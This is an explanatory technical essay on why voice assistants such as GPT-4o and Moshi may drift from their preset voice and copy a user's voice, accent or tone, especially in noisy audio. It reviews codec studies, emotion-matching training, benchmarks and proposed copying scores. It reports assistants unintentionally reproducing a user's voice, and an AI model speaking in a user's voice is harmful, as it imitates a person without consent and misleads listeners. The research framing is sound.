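Developers teach an assistant its preset voice late in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Before that, the model has usually spent far longer learning to continue whatever voice it hears. If the late training used mostly clear speech, its effect may be weaker on noisy or distorted audio, and the model may return to continuing the user's voice. OpenAI has not published how much noisy speech its late training included.

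Noise changes the tokens. For each slice of sound, a codec computes a list of numbers and replaces it with the closest match from a fixed set. When a slice lies almost halfway between two matches, a very small disturbance can switch it from one to the other. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens, including at noise levels that leave speech fully intelligible. The measure is the unit edit distance, which is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, as a percentage of the sequence's length. The table gives some of the results, with an average that also covers a second set of recorded noises.

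| Source of the tokens | Gaussian noise | Pink noise | Brown noise | Bit crushing | Recorded noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT (speech representation, 500 clusters) | 26.4 | 20.4 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 42.4 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 31.1 |
| Mimi, eight levels | 72.7 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 43.6 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
| SpeechTokenizer, first level only | 37.4 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 26.7 |
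| SpeechTokenizer, eight levels | 72.7 | 72.7 | 75.9 | 54.0 | 48.4 | 62.1 |
| StableToken | 12.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 10.2 |

Gaussian noise is a steady hiss, and pink and brown noise have more of their energy at low frequencies. Bit crushing stores each sample with too few bits, which makes the audio sound harsh and grainy. It is the closest effect in the table to the distortion of an overloaded microphone.

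On average, more than half of the tokens from Mimi, Moshi's codec, changed. In the two rows for SpeechTokenizer, the average share of changed tokens more than doubles when the seven acoustic levels are added to the first level, which carries mostly words. Since the acoustic levels carry most of the voice, noise disturbs the description of the speaker more than the description of the words. *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (2024) found that even without added noise, a codec can encode the same stretch of audio differently depending on the sound around it, and that the deeper, acoustic levels are more prone to this.

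That last finding also weakens the argument. If tokens vary this much in clean speech, a changed token isn't necessarily unfamiliar. The hypothesis holds only if noisy input as a whole is unlike the speech the model trained on.

Park, Takamichi and colleagues come closer to measuring this in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026). They ran 13 codecs, including Mimi, on clean speech and on speech mixed with equally strong noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels). The noise was either white noise, which sounds like a hiss, or recordings from offices, cafeterias, restaurants, buses and metro trains. It changed an average of 66% to 100% of the tokens, depending on the codec and the type of noise.

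They also calculated the entropy of the tokens,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of token i. The value 2^H is roughly the number of different tokens the codec uses regularly. For Mimi's first level it was 1,232 on clean speech. White noise lowered H by 2.67 bits, which leaves only about 200 tokens in regular use. The everyday recordings lowered it by 0.31 bits, which leaves about 1,000.

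The order of the tokens changed as well. Park and colleagues measured how uncertain the next token is once the previous one is known. In codecs with several levels, this uncertainty fell by 1.31 bits on average with white noise and rose by 0.63 bits with everyday noise. White noise therefore reduces the input to a narrow, repetitive set of tokens, while everyday noise leaves most of the usual tokens in use but makes their order harder to predict. Either could disrupt a model's output, but at equal strength white noise seems the bigger departure from clean speech. Park and colleagues analysed only the first level of these codecs, so their results provide little evidence about the acoustic tokens.

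In *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, Tseng and Harwath (2025) passed degraded speech, including speech with reverberation (reflections of the voice from the walls of a room), through five codecs and checked how well a speaker-recognition network could still identify the speaker. DAC, at its highest bitrate, performed best overall, but with reverberant speech even DAC lost some of the speaker's identity beyond what the reverberation had already removed. None of these studies tests clipping (the flattening of sound that is too loud for the microphone) or packet loss (gaps left by a bad connection), both of which are common on phone calls.

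Even if unfamiliar tokens make the assistant less likely to keep its preset voice, they don't explain why it would switch to the user's. The model was trained on many voices and might produce any of them. The user's voice is more likely because it is in the conversation, but this mechanism should also cause some drift towards voices that belong to nobody present. If the assistant always switched to the user's voice when it lost its own in noisy conditions, another explanation would fit better.

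Researchers could test this explanation by training one assistant with an ordinary tokeniser, the component that turns sound into tokens, and another with a tokeniser that is more stable under noise. They could then compare how often each assistant copies the user's voice when the audio is noisy. Equal rates would count heavily against this explanation. One stable tokeniser, StableToken, computes each token in five parallel branches that vote on every bit, so if noise pushes one branch over a boundary, the others outvote it. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) describes another, Facto, which cut the edit distance by about half compared with its baselines under the same kinds of noise. Song and colleagues fitted several tokenisers to the same language model and found that StableToken's advantage in understanding speech grew as the noise got worse. They tested speech recognition,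 emotion recognition and speech synthesis, but not the voice of a conversational reply.

If voice assistants copy the user because noisy input is unfamiliar, training on noisy input should also remove the effect. Kyutai added noise to the user's side of some of Moshi's training conversations, occasionally louder than the speech. A version of Moshi trained without that noise should copy the user's voice more often in a loud room. If the two versions copied equally often, unfamiliar input would not be the cause.

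### Two voices in one channel

When a phone is on loudspeaker, its microphone picks up the assistant's reply and sends it back as part of the user's audio. The same happens more faintly in a car, where a passenger may also be talking. The channel that should carry only the user's voice then carries a mixture. A model that has learned to treat every voice on that channel as someone else's now receives its own voice there, and may become less certain which of the two voices to use. This would be a bigger problem for a model that combines all speakers' audio in a single stream.

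The codec can make the mixture harder to separate. Tseng and Harwath tested whether codecs treat two overlapping sounds the way they treat each sound alone, which would mean that

f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y),

where f stands for compressing a sound and rebuilding it. Codecs generally came closer to this at higher bitrates. Mimi was not among the five codecs, but Moshi runs it at a low bitrate. Overlapping voices therefore probably reach Moshi with some distortion, and not simply as one voice on top of the other.

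If copying happens because the assistant's voice mixes with the user's in the microphone, headphones should nearly eliminate it, because they keep the assistant's voice out of the microphone. Copying should cluster around interruptions, and the assistant should copy a passenger about as readily as the user. Copying should also be more common with users who already sound like the preset voice, though it would be hardest to hear in those cases.

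In *WildSpeech-Bench*, background voices reduced the quality of speech models' responses more than other noise did. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* simulates distant speech with 100 recordings of another speaker on an unrelated topic, made 15 decibels quieter, with the high frequencies removed and an echo added. Its automatic judge receives only transcripts, so an assistant that stayed on topic but answered in the wrong voice would pass.

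*What Did I Just Say?* (2026) describes a full-duplex model with one channel for the user's speech, one for its own speech as the loudspeaker plays it, and one for text. A special token marks moments when the user and the model are both talking. This design is meant to help the model track what it has actually said. If confusion between speakers causes copying, the channel for the model's own speech should reduce it. Researchers could easily test this by comparing the model's voice with and without that channel.

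Mixing is a poor explanation for the messages in OpenAI's footnote, because they contained little speech that could overlap with anything. Researchers could test mixing directly by replaying the same conversation twice, once with the channels fully separate and once with the assistant's voice leaking into the user's channel at a known level. If copying were equally common in both, mixing would not be the cause. Moshi would be an awkward choice for this test, because Kyutai trained it with faint, delayed copies of its own voice on the user's channel.

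### A slip that keeps itself going

A model's own earlier tokens influence its next ones, so once it slips into the wrong voice, it can continue in that voice even without background noise. Noise would make copying more likely if it made the first slip more likely or made it harder for the model to return to its preset voice.

An invented example shows how much a small change could do. At 12.5 slices, or frames, per second, an answer of ten seconds has 125 frames. Suppose each frame has the same small chance s of starting a slip, independently of the others. The chance that an answer contains at least one slip is then

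1 − (1 − s)¹²⁵.

If s is 1 in 100,000, about 0.12% of answers contain a slip. If noise raised s to 1 in 10,000, about 1.2% would. In a conversation with 20 such answers, the chance of at least one slip would rise from about 2.5% to 22%. But a tester who listened to 100 separate answers in each condition would expect only about one slip in the noisy set and probably none in the quiet one.

A slip also has to last long enough for someone to hear it. Suppose that after a frame in the wrong voice, the next frame is also wrong with probability q. The average slip then lasts 1/(1 − q) frames. If q is 0.5, that is two frames, or 0.16 seconds, which most listeners would miss. If q is 0.98, it is 50 frames, or four seconds, which is enough for a whole sentence. By raising q, noise could turn unnoticed glitches into obvious copying without making slips more frequent. These values of q are also invented,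 and nobody has published either s or q for a real assistant.

Researchers have seen similar feedback in what full-duplex models say. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied five models and, using controlled experiments, traced their repetition to recent outputs that reinforced themselves. Discouraging repetition and keeping the start of the session in the model's context made conversations more stable without retraining. Voice may behave in the same way. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that some assistants drift away from their first-minute voice in long sessions, but it did not compare the later voice with the user's.

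Feedback alone need not move an assistant's voice towards the user's. In *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer*, researchers cloned a set of speakers' voices with a program called Chatterbox, then cloned the clones, for 50 rounds. Pitch rose, and similarity to the original speakers fell sharply. By the end, the male and female voices had merged into one cluster of speaker embeddings. Chatterbox worked only from its own previous output, so each error carried over to the next round. An assistant also keeps hearing the user, which might pull its errors towards the user's voice, but Chatterbox's drift shows that self-sustaining errors can also produce a voice that doesn't match any particular person's.

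Of the four mechanisms, this is probably the easiest to test, because an experimenter can cause the slip. Moshi's weights are public, so a researcher could stop the model in the middle of an answer, replace one frame of its own past speech with tokens in the user's voice, and let it continue. If it returned to its usual voice within a few frames every time, a single slip could not explain a copied sentence. Repeating the test with noisy user audio would show whether noise slows the recovery.

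### Noise also hides the voice

A noisy recording of the user should produce a worse copy of their voice, and tests of voice-cloning systems support this. *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) tested several systems on voice samples with three levels of added noise, labelled −20, −15 and −10 decibels. Scores fall from the first level to the last, so the labels presumably give the noise relative to the speech, equivalent to signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15 and 10 decibels. The table shows the speaker similarity between the sample and the cloned speech.

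| System | −20 dB | −15 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| HierSpeech++ | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| StyleTTS-2 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| The paper's own model, small version | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The paper's own model, large version | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

VALL-E most closely resembles a speech-to-speech assistant because it works by continuing codec tokens, and it lost 0.10. The large version of the paper's own model lost only 0.03, so moderate noise doesn't necessarily prevent a capable system from picking up a voice. Even the loudest noise in this test was about ten times weaker than the speech, which is less noise than in many cars.

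Other studies also suggest that noise makes voice cloning less accurate. In *OZSpeech* (2025), all the comparison systems got significantly worse on every measure as the noise in the sample increased. In *RVCBench* (2026), many systems struggled to preserve what was distinctive about the speaker, although about half still produced equally intelligible speech. *SceneGuard* (2025) uses background noise to protect recordings from being used to train cloning systems. It adjusts the strength and timing of the noise to lower speaker similarity, so ordinary traffic noise would protect a speaker less.

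The damage that noise does to voice cloning is partly reversible. *Improving Noise Robustness of LLM-based Zero-shot TTS via Discrete Acoustic Token Denoising* (2025) found that noisy samples made the output of LauraTTS, a voice cloning system, much less similar to the speaker. An improved version first predicts what the main acoustic tokens would have been without the noise, and it recovers more of the speaker's voice than cleaning the audio beforehand does. Much of the voice must therefore still be present in the noisy sample. Training that helps an assistant understand noisy speech could also help it pick out the user's voice from the noise.

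*An Investigation of Noise Robustness for Flow-Matching-Based Zero-Shot TTS* (2024) found that noise in a voice sample carried over into the generated speech. If an assistant copied its user's voice from a noisy turn, the copy might therefore include the background noise. A clean copy would suggest that the model took the voice from an earlier, quieter turn.

Earlier turns may best explain how a model could copy a voice that noise hides. A user who has been talking clearly for several minutes has already given the model a good sample of their voice. If a cough or a burst of static follows, the model still has that sample, but the noise may confuse it about what to do next. If so, copying should be common when an inaudible message follows several clear turns, and close to impossible when it opens the conversation, since the model has no voice to copy yet.

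Noise could also make slips more common but the copies less accurate. To extend the invented example, suppose that 80% of slips in a quiet room sound recognisably like the user, but only 40% do in a noisy one. Recognisable copying would still rise from about 0.1% of answers to 0.5%, because the tenfold increase in slips outweighs the halving of the share that sound like the user. If slips became only one and a half times as common, recognisable copying would fall. An experiment that measured only how closely the voices match could miss an increase in how often copying happens.

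The GPT-4o clip may have nothing to do with noise at all, since models can continue a voice from a perfectly clean recording.

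## Copying the user's accent, tone or speaking style

Noise might also lead an assistant to match the user's speaking style, which changes how it speaks but not whose voice it uses. Speaker similarity measures are designed to be largely insensitive to style, so a test that relied on them could miss this change.

Some style matching is intended, and developers train models to do it.

### Training a model to answer in a suitable tone

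In *Sympatheia*, Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4-Voice to adapt its answers to the user's mood. They describe a mood with two numbers between −1 and 1: valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how much energy it has).

The training data consist of about 18,000 synthetic exchanges covering twelve moods. A language model wrote the questions and answers, and a text-to-speech system spoke them in a specified style. In about 12,000 exchanges the user sounds emotional. The other 6,000 pair each of 500 neutrally spoken questions with twelve answers, one per mood. Since the question sounds the same every time, only the valence and arousal values in the model's system prompt indicate which answer is right.

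Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x, z),

where x is the user's speech tokens, z is the pair of mood values and y is the tokens of the example answer. For a third of the examples with a non-neutral mood, Dindar and colleagues left out z, so the model had to judge the mood from the speech itself.

With this objective, the model learns whatever relation between question and answer the examples contain. The objective rewards neither empathy nor imitation, so the important choice is the tone of the example answers. The table shows six of the twelve moods.

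| User's mood | Valence | Arousal | Tone of the example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0.75 | 0.90 | Upbeat, bright, lively |
| Relaxed | 0.25 | −0.60 | Calm, chill, soothing |
| Tired | −0.15 | −0.75 | Low energy, slow, gentle |
| Anxious | −0.40 | 0.65 | Soft, soothing, steady |
| Frustrated | −0.80 | 0.35 | Calm, patient, steady |
| Angry | −0.85 | 0.85 | Calm, firm, controlled |

Excited, relaxed and tired users get a tone much like their own, while anxious, frustrated and angry users get a calmer one.

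Qwen3-Omni, used as an automatic judge, rated the empathy of the answers from their audio on a scale of 1 to 5. When the user sounded emotional and the prompt gave no mood, Sympatheia scored 4.74, the original GLM-4-Voice 3.80 and Qwen3-Omni itself 4.69. When the user sounded neutral and the prompt stated a mood, Sympatheia scored 4.37, GLM-4-Voice 1.76 and Qwen3-Omni 2.59. The judge belongs to the same family as the models that produced the training data, and Dindar and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the scores.

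Twenty people also rated the answers, giving Sympatheia 3.86, Qwen3-Omni 3.32 and GLM-4-Voice 2.23. They heard neutral questions and read the user's mood on screen, so their ratings show that Sympatheia responds well to a stated mood, but not whether it can detect mood from speech.

The sound of the answers changed as well as the words. Across all twelve moods, the correlation between the user's arousal and the average pitch of the answer was 0.40 for Sympatheia and 0.12 for GLM-4-Voice. Because these correlations combine the moods, they can't show whether angry users got the calm voice specified in the training examples.

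Developers can also train tone with rewards, by having a model produce several answers and reinforcing those a judge prefers. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that automatic judges agree with people less, and less consistently, about how an answer sounds than about what it means. They warn that rewarding text and speech tokens together can improve the content while disturbing the rhythm and timbre of the speech. Training an assistant to be more expressive could therefore cause voice drift unrelated to the user's voice. Their method applies the reward only to text tokens and continues to train the model's speech tokens on example answers.

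### Sympathy for anger, or anger returned

When a voice assistant answers a cheerful user cheerfully, it could be responding thoughtfully or just copying the user's tone, because both sound the same. An angry user is a better test, because a thoughtful reply would be calm, so an angry reply suggests copying.

In *EMO-Reasoning*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to rate, from 0 to 1, how reasonable it was to answer a user in a given mood with the same mood or a different one. A happy answer to a happy user got 1.0, and a sad answer to a sad user got 0.9. For an angry user, a neutral answer got 0.8, an angry one 0.4 and a happy one 0.1. Always matching the user's mood would therefore suit happy or sad users better than angry ones.

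Liu and colleagues also built automatic scores. The emotional contagion score rises as the assistant's valence and arousal get closer to the user's. The balancing score applies when the user's emotion is extreme, and is higher when the answer is calmer and more positive. They intend the contagion score for positive moods, but its formula doesn't restrict it to them. An assistant that answered anger with anger would score higher on contagion and lower on balancing. The overall score averages these two with a measure of stability, so it is a poor guide to whether an assistant imitates angry users.

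The ratings of mood combinations are more useful here. When Liu and colleagues applied them to seven models' answers to recorded dialogues, Moshi averaged 0.34 for angry users. For an angry user, only a happy answer rates below 0.4, so the labelling software must have classed some of Moshi's answers as happy. At least part of Moshi's low score therefore came from answering angry users cheerfully, not from copying their anger.

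Training data can encourage a model to copy the user's tone or to answer in a different one. *EchoChat* (2026) describes a model that reasons about the user's feelings in text and chooses a speaking style before it answers. In one example, a user says "Oh, fantastic!" in a disgusted voice, and the model recognises the sarcasm and chooses a comforting style. In *WavBench* (2026), a prompt for writing emotional dialogues uses the user's implied emotion as the "appropriate label". A developer who used such labels as the target tone for answers would teach a model to mirror the user's emotions, including anger.

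Current models don't seem to match the user's intensity, or arousal, very much. *SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) played seven speech-to-speech models questions from recorded human conversations, along with the preceding turns, and compared the models' answers with what the other person had said. The correlation in arousal between question and answer was 0.53 for people and ranged from −0.02 to 0.25 for the models, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live the highest. Six of the models came closer to people in valence, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.29, compared with 0.36 for people. The seventh, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored −0.03.

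In *RoleBreak* (2026), a model played a character while the user's lines were delivered in a neutral, happy, angry or sad tone, with the wording unchanged. The tone shifted the scores for persona, interaction and safety by four to six points, but the score for emotion in the model's own speech by only 0.5. The user's tone seems to have affected what the model did more than how it sounded, although the emotion score may not show which emotion the model expressed.

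### Whether the accent follows the user's

Models can speak in a particular accent when asked. *UltraVoice* (2025) includes training requests such as "Please explain this using a {accent} accent", and similar ones for loudness. Picking up an accent without being asked is a different behaviour, and two studies from 2026 are relevant to it.

Thebaud and colleagues used a classifier to score each question and answer on groups of English accents, such as North American, British Isles and South Asian. They then calculated how steeply the answer's scores rise with the question's. The models' slopes range from 0.28 for Qwen2.5-Omni to 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the slope for the human answers is 0.53. By this measure, some models follow the user's accent about as much as people do, although the paper concludes that none of the seven models follows it.

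The measure may be flawed. The classifier gave most speakers and models a high North American score. If the calculation combines all the accent groups, that shared high score would produce a positive slope even for an assistant that never changed its accent. Pairing each answer with a randomly chosen question would show how much of the slope comes from this effect. Until someone does that, the study can't establish whether the models follow users' accents.

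Shu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *DialectS2S*. They asked six open models questions in three Chinese dialects, without instructing them how to answer, and used language-identification software to check the dialect of each spoken reply. The table gives the percentage of replies in the user's dialect and includes the model they trained.

| Model | Sichuanese | Cantonese | Tianjin |
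|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 2 | 47 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenS2S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 2 | 52 | 2 |
| DialectS2S | 96 | 95 | 91 |

Two models answered about half of the Cantonese questions in Cantonese, but the others mostly replied in Mandarin, so this is close to a null result. Cantonese differs from Mandarin in much more than accent, so those two models may have been choosing a language, as they would for a question in English.

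Shu and colleagues trained OpenS2S, which had never answered in any of the three dialects, on about 3,600 exchanges per dialect, along with Mandarin and English. They synthesised the users' questions from 100 recordings per dialect of male and female speakers, but gave the answers a consistent voice. In these examples, the dialect of the answer depends on the user's dialect, but its voice doesn't depend on who is speaking. Kyutai used the same principle to keep Moshi in one voice.

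The result suggests that developers can train a model to copy a user's dialect without copying their voice. It does not prove this, because Shu and colleagues tested the dialect, quality and clarity of the answers, but not whether the model's voice stayed the same. The training covered dialect words as well as pronunciation, so the result does not show the effect of accent alone.

### How noise could lead to a raised voice

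People involuntarily speak louder in noisy places. They also raise their pitch, lengthen their vowels and put more energy into higher frequencies, which makes them easier to hear. This is called the Lombard effect, after Étienne Lombard, the French doctor who described it in 1911. A model that matches the user's style might therefore answer a driver on a motorway in a raised voice.

Thebaud and colleagues did not vary the noise in their test, so applying their results to noisy audio is an inference. They found a weak match in arousal, which suggests that a shouting user would get back only a slightly more energetic voice, though arousal is not the same as loudness. Phones often level the volume of a recording before sending it, so the model might pick up the strain and higher pitch of a raised voice more than its loudness.

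A model could also mistake a raised voice for an emotion. If a driver spoke loudly to be heard and a model trained like Sympatheia took this for anger, it would answer in a calm, firm tone even though the driver wasn't angry. Dindar and colleagues tested the effect of wrong mood estimates by adding random errors to the valence and arousal values in the prompt. The judge's average score for how well the answers suited the intended mood fell from 4.32 with no errors to 3.79 with errors of a typical size of 0.1, and to 3.30 with errors of 0.5. Nobody has shown that noisy speech produces errors of this size.

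An assistant's voice can also change for reasons other than copying the user. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* reports that GPT-4o spoke faster and at a higher pitch after a user interrupted it, and interprets this as a way of taking back the turn. Two other systems, Freeze-Omni and Sonic, became quieter on average but varied their loudness more. If a passenger's remark or a car horn has the same effect as an interruption, the assistant's voice could change in a noisy car without copying the user's.

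Researchers could test whether a model is matching the speaker's style or reacting to noise by recording people while they hear noise through headphones. The people would raise their voices, but the recordings would contain no noise. If the model raised its voice more for these recordings than for the same sentences spoken in quiet, it would be matching the speaker's style. If it raised its voice only when the researchers mixed noise into ordinary speech, it would be reacting to the noise. Neither result would necessarily be a fault, since a louder answer is useful in a loud car.

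### How people imitate each other

People imitate speech selectively and can partly control it. In a 2026 Ohio State University study, which the American radio station WOWO reported, Kathryn Campbell-Kibler and Cynthia Clopper had 136 American English speakers listen to recordings of a young woman from Perth, Australia. They asked participants to imitate her accent, avoid imitating it, or just repeat the words.

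Participants who tried to avoid the accent largely kept their usual speech. Those given no instruction about imitation tended to copy individual features that stood out to them. Some, for instance, dropped the "r" in "near" but otherwise sounded American. Participants at first copied the woman's vowel in words like "trap", but gradually stopped after hearing her use a broader vowel in words like "bath". Campbell-Kibler proposes that their idea of how she usually sounds overrode the sound they had just heard.

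An assistant that picked up a single feature in this way could easily pass the existing accent tests, because software that labels a whole reply "Mandarin" or "North American" is unlikely to detect one borrowed vowel. Detecting it would require having the assistant say the same words to users with different accents and measuring particular sounds in its speech.

People also adapt less to machines than to each other. For *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent*, Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues (2026) recorded groups talking with an animated alien, while a hidden operator chose its lines from a script. Over 30 sessions, adults' loudness, pitch and emotion were more alike within one round of conversation than across different rounds. The researchers found no such matching between the adults and the alien. The alien asked all the questions, so the lack of matching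 may be due to its role as much as to its being a machine.

Users also may not want an assistant to adapt to how they speak. Mehlman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which female users preferred avatars whose speech became less like their own to avatars whose speech became more like it.

### Accents that do not come from the user

An unexpected accent is weak evidence of imitation, because the assistant may have the same accent with everyone. In March 2026, some owners of Google Home speakers complained that most of the English voices for Gemini, Google's assistant, seemed to have non-native accents. *Hearing unexpected Gemini accents on Google Home?* (Android Authority, 2026) describes one user's recording of the available voices. About half of them sounded South Asian to the reporter, including one that Google had labelled Australian. Google said that version 4.11 of its app fixed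 the problem, but did not explain the cause. The accents probably belonged to the voices themselves, since they were audible while the user was just switching between voices in the settings.

Training can also give a model an accent. Thebaud and colleagues tested seven models on questions from the same set of conversations. The accent classifier placed Qwen2.5-Omni much closer to Asian accents of English than it placed most of the other models, and it placed Mini-Omni closer to Slavic and Semitic accents. The users' voices can't have caused this difference, because they were the same for every model.

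GPT-4o's non-native accents in languages other than English may have a similar origin. If its preset voices came from actors speaking English, the model would have had to extrapolate how those voices sound in a language like Portuguese, and English habits could carry over. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the accent persists when native Portuguese speakers talk to the model, it does not come from the user.

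## Measuring voice copying and testing it under noise

To test whether noise makes an assistant copy its user's voice, researchers need a copying score that software can compute for thousands of answers, and recordings that differ only in their noise. Existing noise benchmarks and studies of voice drift each provide part of what they need.

### A score for copying

Let o be the speaker embedding of an assistant's answer, u the user's and p the preset voice's. A simple copying score is

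D = cos(o, u) − cos(o, p).

D is above zero when the answer sounds more like the user than like the preset voice. In the earlier simplified example, the answer had a speaker similarity of 0.98 to the user and 0.40 to the preset voice, so D is 0.58. The preset voice had a similarity of 0.28 to the user, so an answer in exactly that voice would have a D of 0.28 − 1, or −0.72.

D rises whenever the assistant leaves its preset voice, regardless of which voice it moves toward. Suppose the assistant drifts to a third person's voice, with a similarity of 0.28 to the user's voice and 0.30 to the preset voice. D rises from −0.72 to −0.02, yet the assistant sounds no more like the user than before. Researchers who reported only D, or only the loss of similarity to the preset voice, could mistake ordinary voice drift for copying.

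A second score avoids this:

R = cos(o, u) − cos(p, u).

R measures how much more the answer resembles the user's voice than the preset voice does. It is 0 for the drifted voice and 0.70 for the copied one. It also corrects for users who happen to sound like the preset voice, since every answer will resemble them to some extent.

R can still rise by accident. If an assistant's voice became deeper over a conversation, it would move closer to most men's voices, including the user's if he is a man. Computing R for people the model did not hear in that conversation guards against this. If the assistant is copying, its voice should move towards the user's more than towards theirs.

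The choice of reference recordings can also cause errors. Noise affects speaker embeddings, so the user's embedding should come from a clean recording even when the model heard a noisy one. Otherwise, if the model reproduced some of the noise in its answer, the shared noise could make the answer and the user's recording seem similar. The reference for the preset voice should come from the version of the model being tested, because fine-tuning can change the voice, as it did with Qwen3-Omni.

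Averaging can also hide a short copy. Suppose three seconds of a 30-second answer are in the user's voice. If the other 27 seconds have a similarity of 0.70 to the preset voice and the copied part has 0.10, the average is 0.64, which looks like a slightly unsteady preset voice. A safer method is to cut the answer into pieces of about three seconds and look at the one least similar to the preset voice. Much shorter pieces don't contain enough speech for a reliable embedding.

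### Moshi's consistency test

The closest thing to a published test of voice copying is in the safety section of the 2024 paper on Moshi. To measure how much Moshi takes on the user's voice instead of keeping its own, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. They then used a speaker-recognition model based on WavLM to compute an embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech.

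They compared each segment with two references from the same conversation, Moshi's first segment and the other speaker's first segment. They left out segments that began in the first 15 seconds because Moshi's opening turn was its reference and would have matched itself.

Of the remaining 10,382 segments, 10,249 (98.7%) were closer to Moshi's reference and 133 (1.3%) were closer to the other speaker's (D above zero). The share closer to Moshi's reference was 98.4% for segments that began 20 to 25 seconds into the conversation, and 99.1% to 99.3% for those that began in each five-second window from 25 to 45 seconds. Défossez and colleagues concluded that the voice did not drift over time, and that training the assistant with one consistent voice was "enough to provide robustness at inference time".

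Those windows contain 10,051 segments, of which about 97 were closer to the other speaker. If these segments come from the same set as the total, about 330 others began outside the windows, and roughly one in ten of those was closer to the other speaker. Défossez and colleagues don't discuss the segments outside the windows. They may be short or unusual, but the voice was less steady in them than the headline figure suggests.

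The true rate of copying could be higher or lower than 1.3%. Speaker-recognition models make mistakes, especially on short segments and similar voices, and all 133 cases could be such mistakes. But a segment would still count as Moshi's own voice if Moshi moved only 40% of the way towards the other speaker's voice, or used that voice for only a few words of a long segment.

Comparing Moshi's segments with speakers from other conversations would have narrowed down the possible explanations. If the segments were closer to a speaker from another conversation just as often, in 1.3% of cases, there would be no sign of copying. If that happened in only 0.2% of cases, most of the 133 segments would need another explanation, and copying would be the obvious one.

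The protocol adds no noise and follows the voice for less than a minute. Its results support the claim that Moshi usually keeps its own voice at the start of an ordinary conversation, which is a useful baseline for a noisy test.

### Drift in ten-minute conversations

Kim and colleagues tested assistants for much longer. They simulated 90 English conversations of up to ten minutes with each of four full-duplex models: Moshi, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat. The conversations covered ten everyday topics, such as home cooking and planning a day trip, with three types of user and three runs of each combination.

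A language model wrote the user's lines, and a text-to-speech system spoke them in a single synthetic voice. A speech recogniser transcribed the assistant's answers so that the language model could respond to what the assistant had actually said. If the assistant did not begin to answer within three seconds, the simulated user rephrased the question, and the session ended after three failures in a row.

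Kim and colleagues measured the assistant's voice by cutting its speech into three-second pieces. They averaged the embeddings from the first minute to make a reference, then compared the pieces from each later minute with it. The table shows the mean speaker similarity, with the number of sessions in brackets. A session counted towards a later minute's mean only if it had at least ten seconds of speech in the first minute and five in that later minute.

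| Minutes | Moshi | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.682 (67) | 0.733 (84) | 0.775 (87) | 0.816 (89) |
| 3–4 | 0.654 (61) | 0.698 (84) | 0.771 (83) | 0.806 (85) |
| 5–6 | 0.630 (48) | 0.556 (82) | 0.762 (78) | 0.794 (81) |
| 6–7 | 0.600 (49) | 0.437 (80) | 0.757 (75) | 0.775 (82) |
| 7–8 | 0.590 (43) | 0.327 (78) | 0.764 (65) | 0.688 (77) |
| 8–9 | 0.560 (11) | 0.370 (67) | 0.757 (48) | 0.569 (43) |
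| 9–10 | too few | 0.284 (49) | 0.734 (27) | 0.234 (12) |

In the first row, the voices are almost unchanged but score between 0.68 and 0.82, not 1, because even the same voice gives a somewhat different embedding each time it says something new. Moshi's voice then drifted slowly and PersonaPlex's quickly, while Raon-SpeechChat's held steady for about seven minutes before changing sharply. MiniCPM-o 4.5's voice stayed fairly stable throughout.

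This fits the earlier test, in which Moshi lost only 0.028 between the second minute and the fourth, so a test that stopped after 45 seconds would probably have missed the drift.

The last rows are less reliable because many sessions had ended by then. In the ninth minute, Moshi failed to respond in time to 70% of the user's turns, and its score of 0.560 is based on 11 conversations. The eighth-minute score of 0.590, based on 43 conversations, is stronger evidence that Moshi's voice drifts.

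A low score late in a session also doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant had taken on a different voice. In the last minute, transcripts of PersonaPlex's speech differed from the model's own text on 97.9% of words, and Raon-SpeechChat produced sounds that the recogniser transcribed as "Shyash sh". An embedding of such sounds is weak evidence of whose voice it is.

But the voice began to drift before the speech broke down. PersonaPlex's similarity score had fallen to 0.556 in the sixth minute, when only 12% of its spoken words differed from its text. Moshi's speech matched its text to within about 2% for the first eight minutes, while its voice grew steadily less like the reference. At least in these two models, a listener would have heard intelligible speech in a changing voice.

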